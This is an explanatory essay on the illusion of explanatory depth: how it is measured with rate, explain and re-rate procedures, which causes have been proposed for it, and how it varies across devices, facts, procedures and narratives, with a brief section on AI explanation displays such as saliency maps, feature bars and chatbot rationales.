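# Causes of the illusion of explanatory depth, and which of them AI explanation displays trigger

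## What the illusion is, how it is measured, and three kinds of AI explanation

The illusion of explanatory depth is the tendency to overrate how well one could explain how something works. For example, someone who has used zippers since childhood may rate their understanding of them at 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Asked to write down how a zipper works, the same person can write "the slider goes up and the teeth lock" but has little to add about what makes the teeth lock or why the same slider unlocks them on the way down, so the original rating looks too high. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale, described the illusion in 2002, and other researchers have since found it for political policies, historical events and mental disorders as well as for household devices.

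Machine-learning software now often comes with explanations, such as a coloured overlay on an X-ray, a row of bars beside a credit decision, or a paragraph from a chatbot. These could make people overestimate their understanding, as familiar objects like zippers do. Whether they do, and through which of the causes psychologists have proposed for the original illusion, depends a good deal on how one defines and measures the illusion.

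People have the illusion of explanatory depth when they rate their understanding of a mechanism higher than it is, and they tend not to notice the gaps in their knowledge until they try to explain it. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, reports that people explaining cylinder locks, flush toilets or bicycles may come up with only one or two correct components, and may connect even those wrongly. He thinks such gaps are normal, even among working scientists, and that people get by because they can find others who know more. Someone with these gaps doesn't have the illusion if they judge their understanding correctly, for example by rating their understanding of zippers at 2 and then explaining zippers badly.

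The illusion also differs from general overconfidence, the tendency to be too sure of oneself in all areas. General overconfidence should inflate people's ratings of every sort of knowledge about equally, but people judge their knowledge of facts, such as capital cities, and of everyday procedures fairly well. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski (2009) adds that critics have attacked the idea of a general overconfidence bias on theoretical and methodological grounds. He argues that these criticisms do not undermine Rozenblit and Keil's claim, because it concerns explanation in particular and their experiments do not rest on the assumptions under attack.

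The Dunning-Kruger effect is more closely related to the illusion of explanatory depth. It is usually described as people with little skill at a task overrating how well they perform it. It therefore concerns which people misjudge themselves, whereas the illusion concerns what people misjudge. The two can overlap, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, suggests that the illusion may contribute to the Dunning-Kruger effect, though it notes a continuing dispute over how much of that effect is a statistical artefact. But expertise does not reliably protect people from the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, cite work in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics outside it. This is the reverse of what we would expect if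 people overrated themselves simply because they lacked skill.

### Rate, explain, re-rate

Rozenblit and Keil's procedure is still the standard one, though researchers usually shorten it. It is easiest to follow through an example, here an invented participant named Maria.

Maria's session begins with training on the scale. The experimenters show her what understanding a crossbow would look like at levels 1, 4 and 7, with a sample explanation and pictures for each, so that she knows how much detail a 7 calls for. Without this training, she might take "I understand zippers" to mean "I can work a zipper". She would then lower her rating on learning what the experimenters meant, even though she had been under no illusion.

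She then rates her understanding of a long list of items (48 in the version Gaviria and Corredor summarise). She gives the zipper a 5.

Next she writes explanations of four items from the list. *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment* (Wilson and Marsh, 2024) includes a prompt, adapted from the original, that tells participants to state "how each step causes the next step in one continuous chain", with no gaps from start to finish. Maria writes that pulling the tab makes the slider push the two rows of teeth together, and that the teeth then hook into each other. She rates her understanding of the zipper again and gives it a 3.

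The next step is a diagnostic question that a person could answer only by knowing the mechanism. For a zipper, the question might be why the teeth no longer stay closed behind the slider, even though it still runs up and down. Maria guesses that a tooth is missing. (The usual cause is that the slider's walls have spread too far apart to press the rows together.) She lowers her rating to 2.

Finally, Maria reads a short expert explanation of how a wedge inside the slider splits the rows on the way down, and how the slider's narrowing channel brings them together at an angle on the way up, so that each tooth drops into the hollow of the one opposite. She then rates again what she knew *at the start*. As Ylikoski describes the procedure, all the later ratings are of that initial knowledge. The final one almost has to be, since the expert's text has just taught her how a zipper works.

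Maria's ratings for her four devices might come out like this:

| Device | First rating | After explaining | After the question | After the expert text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zipper | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Flush toilet | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Cylinder lock | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Can opener | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.25 | 2.75 |

The rating drop is the first rating minus a later one. For the zipper it is 5 − 3 = 2 after the written explanation, and across the four devices it averages 5.0 − 4.0 = 1.0. Using the last column, the average drop is 2.25, so a reported drop is hard to interpret without knowing which later rating was used. Most later experiments stop after the second rating. The average also hides the fact that Maria's rating for the can opener did not change when she explained it. Wilson and Marsh found large differences of this kind between real devices and warn that averaging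 can conceal which devices produce an illusion.

In Studies 2 and 3 of the 2002 paper, average ratings fell by about half a standard deviation, the typical spread of the individual ratings. Gaviria and Corredor cite a calculation that gives a Cohen's *d* of 0.49, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random rating from before the explanation would be higher than a random one from after it about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. Accounts of the first device studies tend to sound more dramatic. Ylikoski writes of a strong drop after each re-rating and of participants shocked at their own ignorance, and the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman told Cook, in *You Do Not Think Alone*, that people "failed miserably" at explaining zippers, toilets and ballpoint pens. But by Sloman's account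 the average first rating was around the middle of the scale, so people had hardly claimed to be experts.

In a recent experiment, Wilson and Marsh had undergraduates rate their understanding of twelve household devices, explain six of them, and then re-rate all twelve. The average rating fell from 4.12 to 3.40, a drop of 0.72 on a scale with six steps. The effect is real and fairly consistent, but the typical participant only moves from "I half understand this" to "I understand this rather less than half".

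### What a falling rating measures

In all her ratings, Maria reports how well she thinks she understands, which doesn't measure what she knows. On Ylikoski's account, understanding is an ability. A person who understands a device can fix it, predict what it will do, or answer questions about what would have happened had some part been different. The *feeling* of understanding is useful, partly because it signals when to stop looking for more information, but either the feeling or the ability can be present without the other. A rating on the scale (perceived understanding) tracks the feeling, while measuring the ability requires a test (tested understanding).

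The drop in a person's self-rating can differ from the gap between their perceived and tested understanding. Suppose an engineer marks Maria's written explanations on the same 1 to 7 scale. Her zipper explanation gets a 3, so the gap is 5 − 3 = 2, the same as her rating drop. Her can opener explanation gets a 2 because she wrote, with complete confidence, that the toothed wheel saws through the lid, when in fact that wheel grips the rim and a smooth one does the cutting. The gap here is 4, her worst misjudgement of the session, yet her rating did not drop at all. Her flush toilet explanation gets a 5, which matches her initial rating, but the effort of writing it shook her confidence and she lowered her rating to 4. Her rating dropped even though she had not overestimated her understanding.

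Ratings can also fall for reasons unrelated to explaining. People often rate themselves higher the first time they are asked than the second, even if nothing happens in between, and they may take the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) raise both possibilities in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, and two of their three experiments included a control group that explained nothing. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, notes that this group's ratings also fell, though by less than those of the groups that explained something. Part of the usual drop therefore comes from rating twice, and only the drop beyond the control group's can be attributed to explaining.

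Wilson discusses another rival account, regression to the mean, in which extreme ratings are partly errors that tend not to recur. This could explain why a particular rating of 7 falls. It is a much weaker explanation for a fall in a whole group's average from the middle of the scale, since regression should raise the lowest ratings as it lowers the highest.

Trying to explain one thing can also lower people's ratings of how well they understand things they never explained. Meyers and colleagues found that participants who had tried to explain how a zipper works then reported knowing less about how snow forms. In Wilson and Marsh's experiment, ratings fell even further for the six devices that participants had left unexplained than for the six they had written about. Failing to explain a zipper seems unlikely to reveal a specific gap in someone's knowledge of toasters, so the failure more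 likely lowers people's confidence in this whole kind of knowledge. Re-rating alone cannot show whether that loss of confidence is justified or, as Wilson and Marsh suggest, an overgeneralisation.

The rating drop is still informative. In earlier work, Wilson and Marsh had coders count the causal links in each written explanation, meaning the places where one part acts on another. For the devices people explained, explanations with fewer links came with larger drops. The quality of the explanations made no difference to the change in ratings for unexplained devices. A drop shows that people have changed their assessment of their own understanding, and with a control group it also shows that explaining contributed to the change, but showing that the first rating was wrong requires a test of their understanding.

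### Three AI displays, and two things to misjudge

A saliency map is a coloured overlay, often running from blue to red, that marks the regions of an image that most affected a model's output. If a model outputs "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray, the viewer might see the same X-ray with a red patch over the lower part of one lung.

Feature bars are used for models that work from a list of inputs. A bank's model might take in an applicant's income, debts and missed payments and return a risk score. The display gives each input a bar. The bar's direction shows whether the input raised or lowered the score, and its length shows by how much. If the input is text, coloured shading on the words can show the same information.

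Chatbots explain things in ordinary prose. They can explain a subject, such as how a zipper works, or give a rationale, which is a set of reasons for their own answer. Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text produced before the answer, and the user may see it in full or as a summary. A rationale or trace may not report what actually produced the answer, and the degree to which it does is called its faithfulness.

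People asked about a zipper can overrate only their understanding of the zipper, but people shown these AI displays can overrate their understanding of the *AI system*, the *subject*, or both. A doctor looking at the red patch on the X-ray may overrate her grasp of what the model responds to and what it would output for the next patient, or her grasp of pneumonia and what it looks like on a film. The loan applicant's bars describe the bank's model, yet he may come away believing that he knows why people in general default on loans. A chatbot's account of the zipper explains zippers but not the chatbot. When a chatbot gives reasons for its own medical answer, the same few sentences can lead readers to overrate their understanding of both the chatbot and the medicine.

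Understanding of the system and understanding of the subject need different tests. To test understanding of the system, researchers can show people a new case, ask them to predict the output, and run the model to check. To test understanding of the subject, researchers need to take the display away and ask people to explain the subject or solve a new problem unaided, because people may mistake information a machine can readily supply for their own knowledge. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* names this mistake as one likely cause of the illusion, with search engines and AI as examples, and adds that people may also mistake a shallow answer from such a source for a deep one. Both suggestions concern understanding of the subject. A reader can know how little they understand about a chatbot and still greatly overestimate how much they have learned from it.

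## Theory: the proposed causes and what each predicts

Someone rating 48 devices spends only a few seconds on each. That is too little time to go through a toilet's parts and count the gaps in their understanding, so they must base the rating on something quicker. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, point to cues such as how familiar a thing is and how easily the mind processes it. Each proposed cause of the illusion is a guess about which cues people use, or about why nothing corrects the resulting ratings.

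### The feeling behind the rating

Philosophers call the quick judgement the sense of understanding. It is the feeling that an explanation makes sense, which Charles Peirce compared to a key turning in a lock. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) says this feeling is not sufficient for a good explanation, since alchemists surely had it too, and Galen must have felt very satisfied when he traced melancholy to black bile. Trout thinks the feeling isn't necessary either. He regards it as a kind of confidence, increased by general overconfidence and by hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, once one has learned an answer, that one knew it all along.

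Ylikoski views the feeling of understanding more favorably, as a rough gauge. Having it gives people the confidence to try things, lacking it makes them more cautious, and gaining it rewards them for finding things out. If the feeling came only with complete understanding, people would hardly ever stop inquiring. He also notes that the feeling seems all-or-nothing ("now I've got it!"), although understanding comes in degrees and always concerns some particular aspect of a thing. A person may know a computer's software well but its hardware hardly at all. Someone who has grasped one aspect could plausibly take the feeling to mean that they understand the rest too.

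General overconfidence can't be the main cause, since people judge their knowledge of facts fairly well. Hindsight bias is hard to reconcile with the last step of Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. Ylikoski reports that participants' ratings of their initial knowledge fell again after they read an expert's explanation, whereas hindsight bias should have raised the ratings by making participants feel that they already knew the explanation. The cause seems to be something more specific to explanation.

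Keil and the philosopher Robert Wilson (not the Wilson of the household-device experiments) had already described the "shallows of explanation" in *The Shadows and Shallows of Explanation*, by which they meant that individuals are surprisingly bad at explaining things, even though explanations are everywhere in daily life. The 2002 paper added that people don't notice how shallow their explanations are, and suggested four reasons why.

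### Four causes and a flush toilet

Omar, another invented participant, gives the flush toilet a 5. Asked to explain it, he writes that the handle lets water out of the tank, the water washes the bowl clean, and the tank fills up again.

In the siphonic toilets common in North America, the handle lifts a rubber flapper at the bottom of the tank, and several litres of water drop into the bowl at once. The water in the bowl rises over a bend in the outlet pipe, hidden inside the porcelain, and fills the pipe. Water running down the far side of the bend then pulls the rest of the bowl's contents after it, until air gets in and breaks the siphon. Meanwhile, a float in the tank sinks with the water and opens the inlet valve, then rises and closes it as the tank refills. Omar left out the bend, the siphon and the float, so his rating of 5 looks too high.

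Omar has, however, had the lid off his tank once or twice. With it off, he could watch the chain pull up the flapper and the float go down, and work out most of what the tank does. The visible-parts cause is the mistake of treating what you can work out while looking at a thing as something you already know. Omar remembers very little about the tank, but he has never had reason to notice because he could always look.

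Rozenblit and Keil compare this with change blindness blindness, which is most people's mistaken certainty that they would notice a large change to a scene. People often miss such changes when something briefly interrupts their view, an error called change blindness. In some experiments, half the observers failed to notice that two people in a photograph had swapped heads while the observers' eyes were moving. People can check any detail of a scene just by looking at it, which may be why the whole scene seems to be in mind at once.

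If visible parts explain Omar's 5, he should give a lower rating to an equally complicated device that hides its workings. His rating should also fall less if the open tank stays in front of him while he explains. If people gave the same ratings to a toilet with a glass tank as to one with a porcelain tank, that would count against this cause. Visible parts can't be the only cause, because people also have the illusion about political policies, which have no parts to look at.

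Omar's rating may also be partly due to label confusion, in which knowing what a part is called can feel like knowing what it does. He knows the words "siphon" and "float valve". In level confusion, someone gains real insight into one level of a system and assumes that it extends to the levels below. Ylikoski gives the example of a car. One can describe what the brakes do in general terms, then what the brake lines and pads do, and then break those down further. The feeling of insight from the general description can be mistaken for an understanding of every level. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* applies the same idea to physics, where people may think that they understand the mechanism behind a phenomenon because they know the phenomenon as they observe it.

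Either can occur without the other, though the two are easy to confuse because anyone who learns the main components of a device usually learns their names at the same time. Suppose Omar's sister sells bathroom fittings. She can name the flapper, the float, the fill valve and the trapway (the bend in the outlet), but believes that the trapway is there to catch dropped rings. She knows the labels but understands almost nothing of the mechanism, at any level. His neighbour knows none of the names. She understands that a sudden rush of water from the tank empties the bowl, and assumes that she therefore knows why a slow trickle would not.

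The sister and the neighbour might both choose a 5, but different lessons would inflate their ratings. Label confusion predicts that teaching people only the names of parts will raise their perceived understanding but not their tested understanding. Level confusion doesn't predict this. It predicts that a short, accurate account of how the tank and bowl work together, without mentioning the siphon, will make people more confident that they understand the siphon. If their confidence about the siphon didn't rise, that would count against level confusion but have no bearing on label confusion.

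When Omar writes that the water "washes the bowl clean", he has no sign that his explanation is unfinished. He could stop there, or at the siphon, or go on to ask why water running down one side of a bend pulls more water up the other. The unclear end point is this lack of any clear mark at which an explanation counts as complete. Ylikoski points out that the question itself gives little idea of what the final answer will look like, which makes it hard to test oneself. He thinks this is harder for scientists, because they have no expert's answer to compare with their own.

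Omar should therefore give a lower first rating if he has already seen a list of everything a full explanation must cover. The crossbow training already sets a standard, yet ratings still fall, which weakens the case a little. But Omar can't learn from a model answer about crossbows that an explanation of toilets must include a bend in a pipe.

Rozenblit and Keil's last suggestion is lack of rehearsal. Omar has flushed toilets many thousands of times but has probably never explained one, so he has no past failures to judge by. People who often explain devices and find out when they get them wrong, such as repair instructors and perhaps parents of young children who ask many questions, should judge their own understanding better. People who fail to explain some devices also lower their ratings of others, which fits this cause because one failure would be informative to someone who has rarely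 tried to explain anything similar. Graduates who overrate their grasp of their own subject fit it less well, since they presumably had to explain that subject in examinations, though the examinations may have been long ago or may not have asked for a full mechanism.

Ylikoski thinks explaining things more often and more explicitly might help with both unclear end points and lack of rehearsal. He is not very hopeful, though, because research on reading has found that people do not easily learn to judge their own comprehension.

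Unclear end points and lack of rehearsal explain why Omar has poor information about his own understanding, but not why he overestimates it. Someone with no standard and no record might just as well choose a low rating, such as 2. One way to explain the overestimate is to add the sense of understanding. A visible part, a familiar name or a true outline of the device could trigger that feeling, and Omar has no clear end point or remembered failure to check it against. If so, a list of required points should matter most for the devices that people feel surest about.

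### Thinking abstractly, and knowing what a thing is for

Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and Jeffrey Zemla proposed in 2010 that people overestimate their understanding because they think too abstractly. Omar may think of a toilet as something that carries waste away with water. That description is complete in the abstract, so he doesn't notice that it leaves out the bend. The proposal overlaps with level confusion, but the proposed cause is a frame of mind rather than what a person knows about toilets. An unrelated task that makes people think concretely, such as describing how they get dressed rather than why, should therefore lower their first ratings of how well they understand toilets.

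Zemla and Corral report that a task of this kind changed the size of the illusion without changing the first ratings, which is a problem for a theory about why first ratings are too high. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, studied the effect of power. One theory holds that having power over others makes people think more abstractly, so power should enlarge the illusion if abstract thinking causes it. In three studies with a total of 607 participants, power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion. This is weak evidence against the proposal, because the test depends on power changing how abstractly people think.

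A simpler possibility is that Omar rated his functional understanding instead of the mechanistic understanding the experimenters were asking about. His functional understanding covers what a toilet is for, how to use one, and perhaps that jiggling the handle stops it running. Zemla and Corral describe this as attribute substitution, in which people answer an easy question in place of a hard one. The mistake is easy to make because people use the same words to ask about both kinds of understanding. Someone struggling to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker may ask "How does this work?" to find out which button to press, not how short-range radio works.

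Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, use this to object to the original experiments. The instructions asked people only how well they felt they understood each item, but the later task required them to explain its parts and causes. If people first rated their knowledge of an item's function and later their knowledge of its mechanism, the two ratings aren't directly comparable. In that case, people asked about physical workings from the start should show a smaller drop in ratings, and in their experiment they did.

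Whether that result shows an illusion depends on how it is read. If Omar misunderstood the question, he may have correctly rated what he thought it asked about. But Zemla and Corral note that the training on the scale should already have made the question's meaning clear. Someone who still draws on knowledge of function after that training has understood the question but misjudged their own knowledge.

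Functional substitution also predicts no illusion for things that have no function, such as tides and earthquakes. People do overrate their understanding of these, so substitution cannot be the only cause. It fits findings about politics better. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* reports that explaining how a policy works undermined the illusion, while listing reasons for preferring a policy did not. Zemla and Corral suggest that listing reasons keeps people thinking about what a policy is for. But lack of rehearsal would also explain this contrast, because people often give reasons for their politics and seldom feel that they have failed.

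### Opposite predictions about exposed insides

Suppose two groups rate how well they understand a flush toilet, one looking at a photograph of it with the tank lid on and the other at a photograph with the lid off. The visible-parts cause predicts higher ratings with the lid off, because people can see the float, chain and flapper and mistake what they see for what they already know. Functional substitution predicts lower ratings with the lid off, because seeing the parts reminds people that the question is about how the toilet works, so they stop rating how well they can use it.

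Rozenblit and Keil found that people gave higher ratings to devices with more visible parts relative to hidden ones. The visibility of the parts may not be the cause, since Zemla and Corral observe that such devices also tend to have fewer parts in total and so may be easier to understand. When Zemla and Corral compared pictures of the same devices whole and with their parts exposed, people gave lower ratings when they saw the parts.

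That favours functional substitution but does not rule out the visible-parts cause. Both could operate at once, with the larger effect hiding the smaller. The kind of picture may also matter. A picture of a stapler in six pieces shows the parts but not how they act on one another, and those relations are what people are thought to infer from seeing an object. A film of an open toilet tank during a flush would be a fairer test of the visible-parts cause.

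### Other people's knowledge, ease, and pride

Sloman, Rabb and colleagues propose that people count knowledge they can get from elsewhere as their own. Omar, for example, can phone a plumber or look up toilets in a few seconds. He would be mistaken to rate his own understanding a 5 because of what the plumber knows, but relying on others is not itself a mistake. Keil points out that most researchers who use brain scanners have a very modest grasp of how the scanner's signals become results. They trust colleagues who know more, and those colleagues rely on others in turn. Ylikoski adds that a person's sense of understanding does not show what other people understand, so scientists judging what their whole field understands have to rely on signs such as reputation.

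If Omar is borrowing experts' knowledge, his rating of his own understanding should rise when he hears that engineers have worked out how a new toilet works, and fall when he hears that nobody has. It should rise little if the engineers keep the explanation a trade secret, since he can't access it. Prestige might matter too, as *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may credit an authority with knowing more than it does. If ratings stayed the same whatever people heard about the experts, that would be evidence against borrowed knowledge.

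Borrowed knowledge resembles the visible-parts cause because in both, people count information outside their heads as their own knowledge. Removing one support at a time can tell the two causes apart. Omar's rating should stay the same with an open tank and no phone if he relies on visible parts, and with a phone and no tank if he relies on other people.

Fluency, the ease with which a person reads or processes something, could produce the illusion without a tank or a plumber. Toilets are so familiar that thinking about them takes no effort, and Omar may mistake that ease for understanding. Familiarity is a poor guide to what people remember. Zemla and Corral cite an experiment in which fewer than half of participants picked the real US penny out of fifteen drawings. They also cite one in which people became more confident that they could land a plane after watching a video of a pilot doing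 it, though a professional pilot had called the video "100% useless". Fluency plausibly explains that result, since the video makes landing easier to picture, but the experiment measured confidence in a skill, not in understanding a mechanism.

If fluency causes the illusion, people should rate their understanding higher after reading a description in clear print than after reading the same description in print that is hard to read. Evidence that legibility and repetition made no difference would count against this cause. Fluency overlaps with label confusion because familiar names are easy to process, but a difficult name can help distinguish the two. Learning the term "siphonic trapway" gives Omar a new label, which should raise his rating if labels mislead him. The term is also clumsy, so it should lower his rating or have no effect if he relies on how easy it is to process.

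Finally, Omar may not want to admit that he doesn't know how a toilet works. Gaviria and Corredor include the wish to appear informed among the causes of the illusion. If they are right, people should give lower first ratings when they answer anonymously, or when they earn money for ratings that match their later test scores. On its own, the wish seems a weak explanation. Someone who had knowingly exaggerated would hardly feel the shock that Ylikoski reports. The wish could work without people noticing it, but then it should also inflate their ratings of how well they know capital cities, since knowing those makes a person look at least as informed.

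Because several causes can raise the same rating, a useful experiment changes one and holds the others still:

| Cause | What it predicts | Decisive test, and the result that would count against the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Visible parts | Ratings are higher for a device in view and drop less if it stays in view | Remove the device from half the participants before they explain it. Equal rating drops count against. |
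| Label confusion | Names raise perceived understanding but not tested understanding | Teach the names of parts and nothing else. Unchanged ratings count against. |
| Level confusion | A true account of the main components raises confidence about lower levels | Teach the top level only, then ask for ratings of the level below. Unchanged ratings count against. |
| Unclear end point | A known finishing line lowers first ratings | Give everyone the same questions about the mechanism, but tell only half that these cover a full explanation. Equal first ratings count against. |
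| Lack of rehearsal | Practice with feedback makes people better judges of new devices | Mark people's explanations of one set of devices, then compare ratings with test scores on another set. No gain in accuracy counts against. |
| Abstract thinking | A concrete frame of mind lowers first ratings | Induce it with a task that mentions no device. Unchanged first ratings count against. |
| Functional understanding standing in for mechanistic | General ratings follow knowledge of use | Collect separate ratings for use and for workings. A general rating that follows only the workings counts against. |
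| Borrowed knowledge | Ratings rise when experts understand a thing and one can reach what they know | Describe an invented phenomenon, varying what experts know and whether they share it. Equal ratings count against. |
| Fluency | Easier processing raises ratings | Show the same text in clear and in hard-to-read print. Equal ratings count against. |
| Wish to appear informed | Privacy and rewards for accuracy lower first ratings | Pay people for ratings that match their test scores. Equally inflated ratings count against. |

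## Comparisons across kinds of knowledge: why mechanisms mislead more than facts or procedures

Several of the proposed causes should have little effect on how well people think they know the names of capital cities. A capital's name has no moving parts to look at and no underlying levels of mechanism, and someone who tries to recall it usually finds out within seconds whether they can. If those causes are right, people should overrate their knowledge of capitals much less than their understanding of locks. Rozenblit and Keil tested this in Studies 7 to 10 of their 2002 paper by keeping the routine of rating, answering and rating again, but changing what people rated.

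Their facts were capital cities, their procedures included baking a cake, and their narratives were film plots. They also found the illusion for natural phenomena such as tides and rainbows, so it extends beyond man-made devices. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's summary of the other results, the illusion disappeared for procedures and was much smaller for facts and narratives. Skeptophilia's *the illusion of understanding* (2015), a blog post about the paper, notes that ratings for capitals fell, but far less than ratings for devices. Ylikoski adds that people were not surprised by what they turned out to know about facts, procedures and stories.

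The result for procedures has held up better than the result for stories. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis, reports preregistered experiments that retested both. People again showed no illusion for common procedures, but they did show one for the plots of films they knew well, contrary to the 2002 finding.

Children show a similar contrast between devices and procedures. Candice Mills and Keil (2004) studied 48 children in each of kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade, roughly ages five to ten. Second and fourth graders clearly lowered their ratings of how well they understood devices after trying to explain them, but children did not show the illusion for procedures. The illusion therefore doesn't require a long education or an adult's pride in being well informed.

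The kindergarten children did not show the same clear drop in their ratings for devices. This result is harder to interpret, because a five-year-old who gives a poor explanation and is pleased with it will keep the same rating, and so will one who knew the limits of their understanding all along. Mills and Keil also had adults rate the children's explanations, and those ratings can distinguish the two children.

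| Kind of knowledge | Sample items | Does the illusion appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | Zipper, sewing machine | Yes, in adults and in second and fourth graders |
| Natural phenomena | Tides, rainbows | Yes, in adults |
| Facts | Capital cities | Only weakly |
| Narratives | Film plots | Only weakly in 2002, but clearly enough to detect for familiar films in the later retest |
| Procedures | Cooking pasta, baking a cake | No, in adults or in children |

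### A capital, a recipe and a lock

Maria, the participant who gave the cylinder lock a 4, could also rate how well she knows the capital of Peru and how to cook pasta. She can test her knowledge of the capital while she rates it, by seeing whether "Lima" comes to mind. She can also run through the steps for pasta in a few seconds, from boiling the water to draining it, and she has eaten her own pasta often enough to know whether her method works.

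Maria has much less to go on with the lock. To open it, a plug has to turn inside a fixed housing. Spring-loaded pins, each cut into two pieces, cross the boundary between plug and housing and stop the plug from turning. The right key raises each pin until its cut lines up with that boundary, which frees the plug. Maria could believe that the key pushes a bolt aside and still get into her flat every evening, so using the lock would not correct her.

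Four properties could account for the difference between these items.

| | Capital of Peru | Cooking pasta | Film plot | Cylinder lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a clear end point? | Yes, one word | Yes, edible pasta | Partly: the film ends, but a retelling could include more or less detail | No |
| Do people often produce the answer? | Sometimes, at school or in quizzes | Yes, by cooking | Sometimes, but rarely the whole plot | Hardly ever |
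| Do people notice failure at once? | They notice a blank, but perhaps not a wrong answer | Usually, on tasting it | Only if someone else remembers the film better | No, because the key still works |
| Does the content have nested levels? | No | Few that a cook needs | Some, such as the motives behind events | Yes: the lock, the pins, then the springs and cuts |

The lock differs from the pasta on all four properties, so a comparison between devices and procedures can't show which one matters. Unclear end points, lack of rehearsal and level confusion could all contribute. The missing feedback makes the lack of rehearsal worse, because the key works whether or not Maria understands the lock, so she would have no record of failures even if she thought about locks often.

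The comparisons rule out some simpler explanations. Cooking pasta takes several steps in a fixed order, so writing out a sequence doesn't by itself make ratings fall. Film plots involve causes and effects, so causal content alone doesn't make ratings fall either. People overrate their understanding of tides as well as devices, so the cause isn't peculiar to manufactured objects.

The film result from Waterloo, if it is right, suggests that people can overrate their knowledge even when there are few nested levels to confuse. A film has an ending and relatively few levels, but people rarely retell a whole plot and seldom have anyone correct them, so the cause may be a lack of rehearsal and feedback. Or a familiar title may make the film feel well remembered. One experiment on films isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

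Rarely performed procedures could help separate the effect of practice from that of the other properties. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives making an international phone call as an example of knowledge that people overrate less than their understanding of mechanisms. Someone who makes such a call once a year has had little practice, but the task has a clear end point because the phone at the other end rings. If such callers judged their knowledge accurately, a clear end point or prompt feedback would seem more important than practice. The result would be weaker evidence for this if most participants regularly phoned family abroad.

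A cleaner experiment would keep the topic the same and change only the question. Maria could rate how well she knows how to cook pasta and how well she understands why boiling water softens it. If her ratings fell only for the softening, familiarity with the topic could not be the reason, because pasta is equally familiar in both cases. The two questions would still differ in rehearsal, feedback and levels.

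### Could the drop be an artefact?

Comparing kinds of knowledge also helps test whether the rating drop measures an illusion. If people lowered their ratings merely because they were asked twice, they should do so for how to make pasta as well as for how a zipper works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ratings fall by 1.0 for devices, 0.2 for capitals and 0 for procedures. If asking twice lowers every kind of rating by the same amount, the result for procedures suggests that this amount is zero. Even if asking twice caused the whole drop for capitals, it could explain only 0.2 of the drop for devices, and the other 0.8 would need another explanation.

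This is a good argument against any artefact that affects all ratings equally, but a weaker one against an artefact that mainly affects ratings of mechanisms. For example, Wilson notes that the control participants in Meyers and colleagues' experiments, whose ratings also fell, had copied out an explanation instead of composing one. Rating twice would not easily explain that fall, because ratings of procedures don't fall as well. Perhaps copying out an explanation makes people notice how much there is to know. If so, subtracting the control group's drop would remove part of the illusion along with the artefact.

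Regression to the mean is easier to deal with. It pulls high and low ratings towards the middle, so it would lower a group's average only if the experimenters had selected people or devices with high first ratings. Wilson avoided this by choosing two sets of six devices in advance and having a different group of students explain each set. First ratings for explained and unexplained devices did not differ reliably.

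Wilson also tried to test regression by bringing 133 students back about eight days after they had explained six devices. Their ratings of those devices had risen a little since the end of the first session but were still below where they had started. Wilson takes this as evidence against regression, but it is weak evidence because regression would also produce this result. If the first ratings were high by chance, that chance would be no more likely to recur after a week than after ten minutes, so the later ratings should stay lower. The way Wilson assigned the devices is a better argument against regression.

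#### People may change how they read the scale

The comparison with procedures has a serious problem if people first rate how well they know what a zipper is for and only later rate how well they know how it works. "How well do you know how to cook pasta?" is much harder to misread, so misunderstanding the question could make ratings fall for zippers but not for pasta.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this with 83 students, who rated their understanding of fifteen objects and later explained two of them, a zipper and a manual air pump. Some students received the general instructions from 2002, while others rated how deeply they understood each object's physical and mechanical workings. Between the first rating and the one after the diagnostic question, ratings fell less in the group that rated workings, a difference of 0.60 standard deviations across the two objects combined. In that group, the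 drop disappeared for the air pump and was smaller for the zipper.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz conclude that the illusion largely reflects a switch from rating function to rating mechanism. The evidence is somewhat weaker than their statistics suggest, because their combined analysis appears to count the zipper and the pump as separate observations, although many students rated both and one person's ratings tend to be correlated. Two objects are also a narrow basis for a claim about devices in general, and such a switch can't explain the illusion for tides. Still, the experiment makes it likely that some of the drop in ratings for devices comes from how people read the question.

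Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also had some students compare each object with closely related things after the first rating but before the explanation. These students listed the related things and wrote how they resembled the object and differed from it. For a zipper, they often listed buttons, Velcro and staples. The other students only described what the object looked like. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz thought the comparisons would bring out how the object works, leading to deeper explanations and higher later ratings. Instead, the drop in ratings grew by 0.45 standard deviations overall, mainly for the zipper.

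The comparisons may have shown students how much their explanations were missing, or students may have found the task hard and lowered their ratings for that reason. Many wrote only that buttons and zippers "hold things together", without saying how, so the task may also have failed to deepen their explanations. Nobody independently scored the explanations, so we can't tell which happened. The students gave their first ratings before the task, so it could not have inflated them. The size of a drop therefore depends partly on what people do between the two ratings, so a larger drop doesn't necessarily mean a larger initial mistake.

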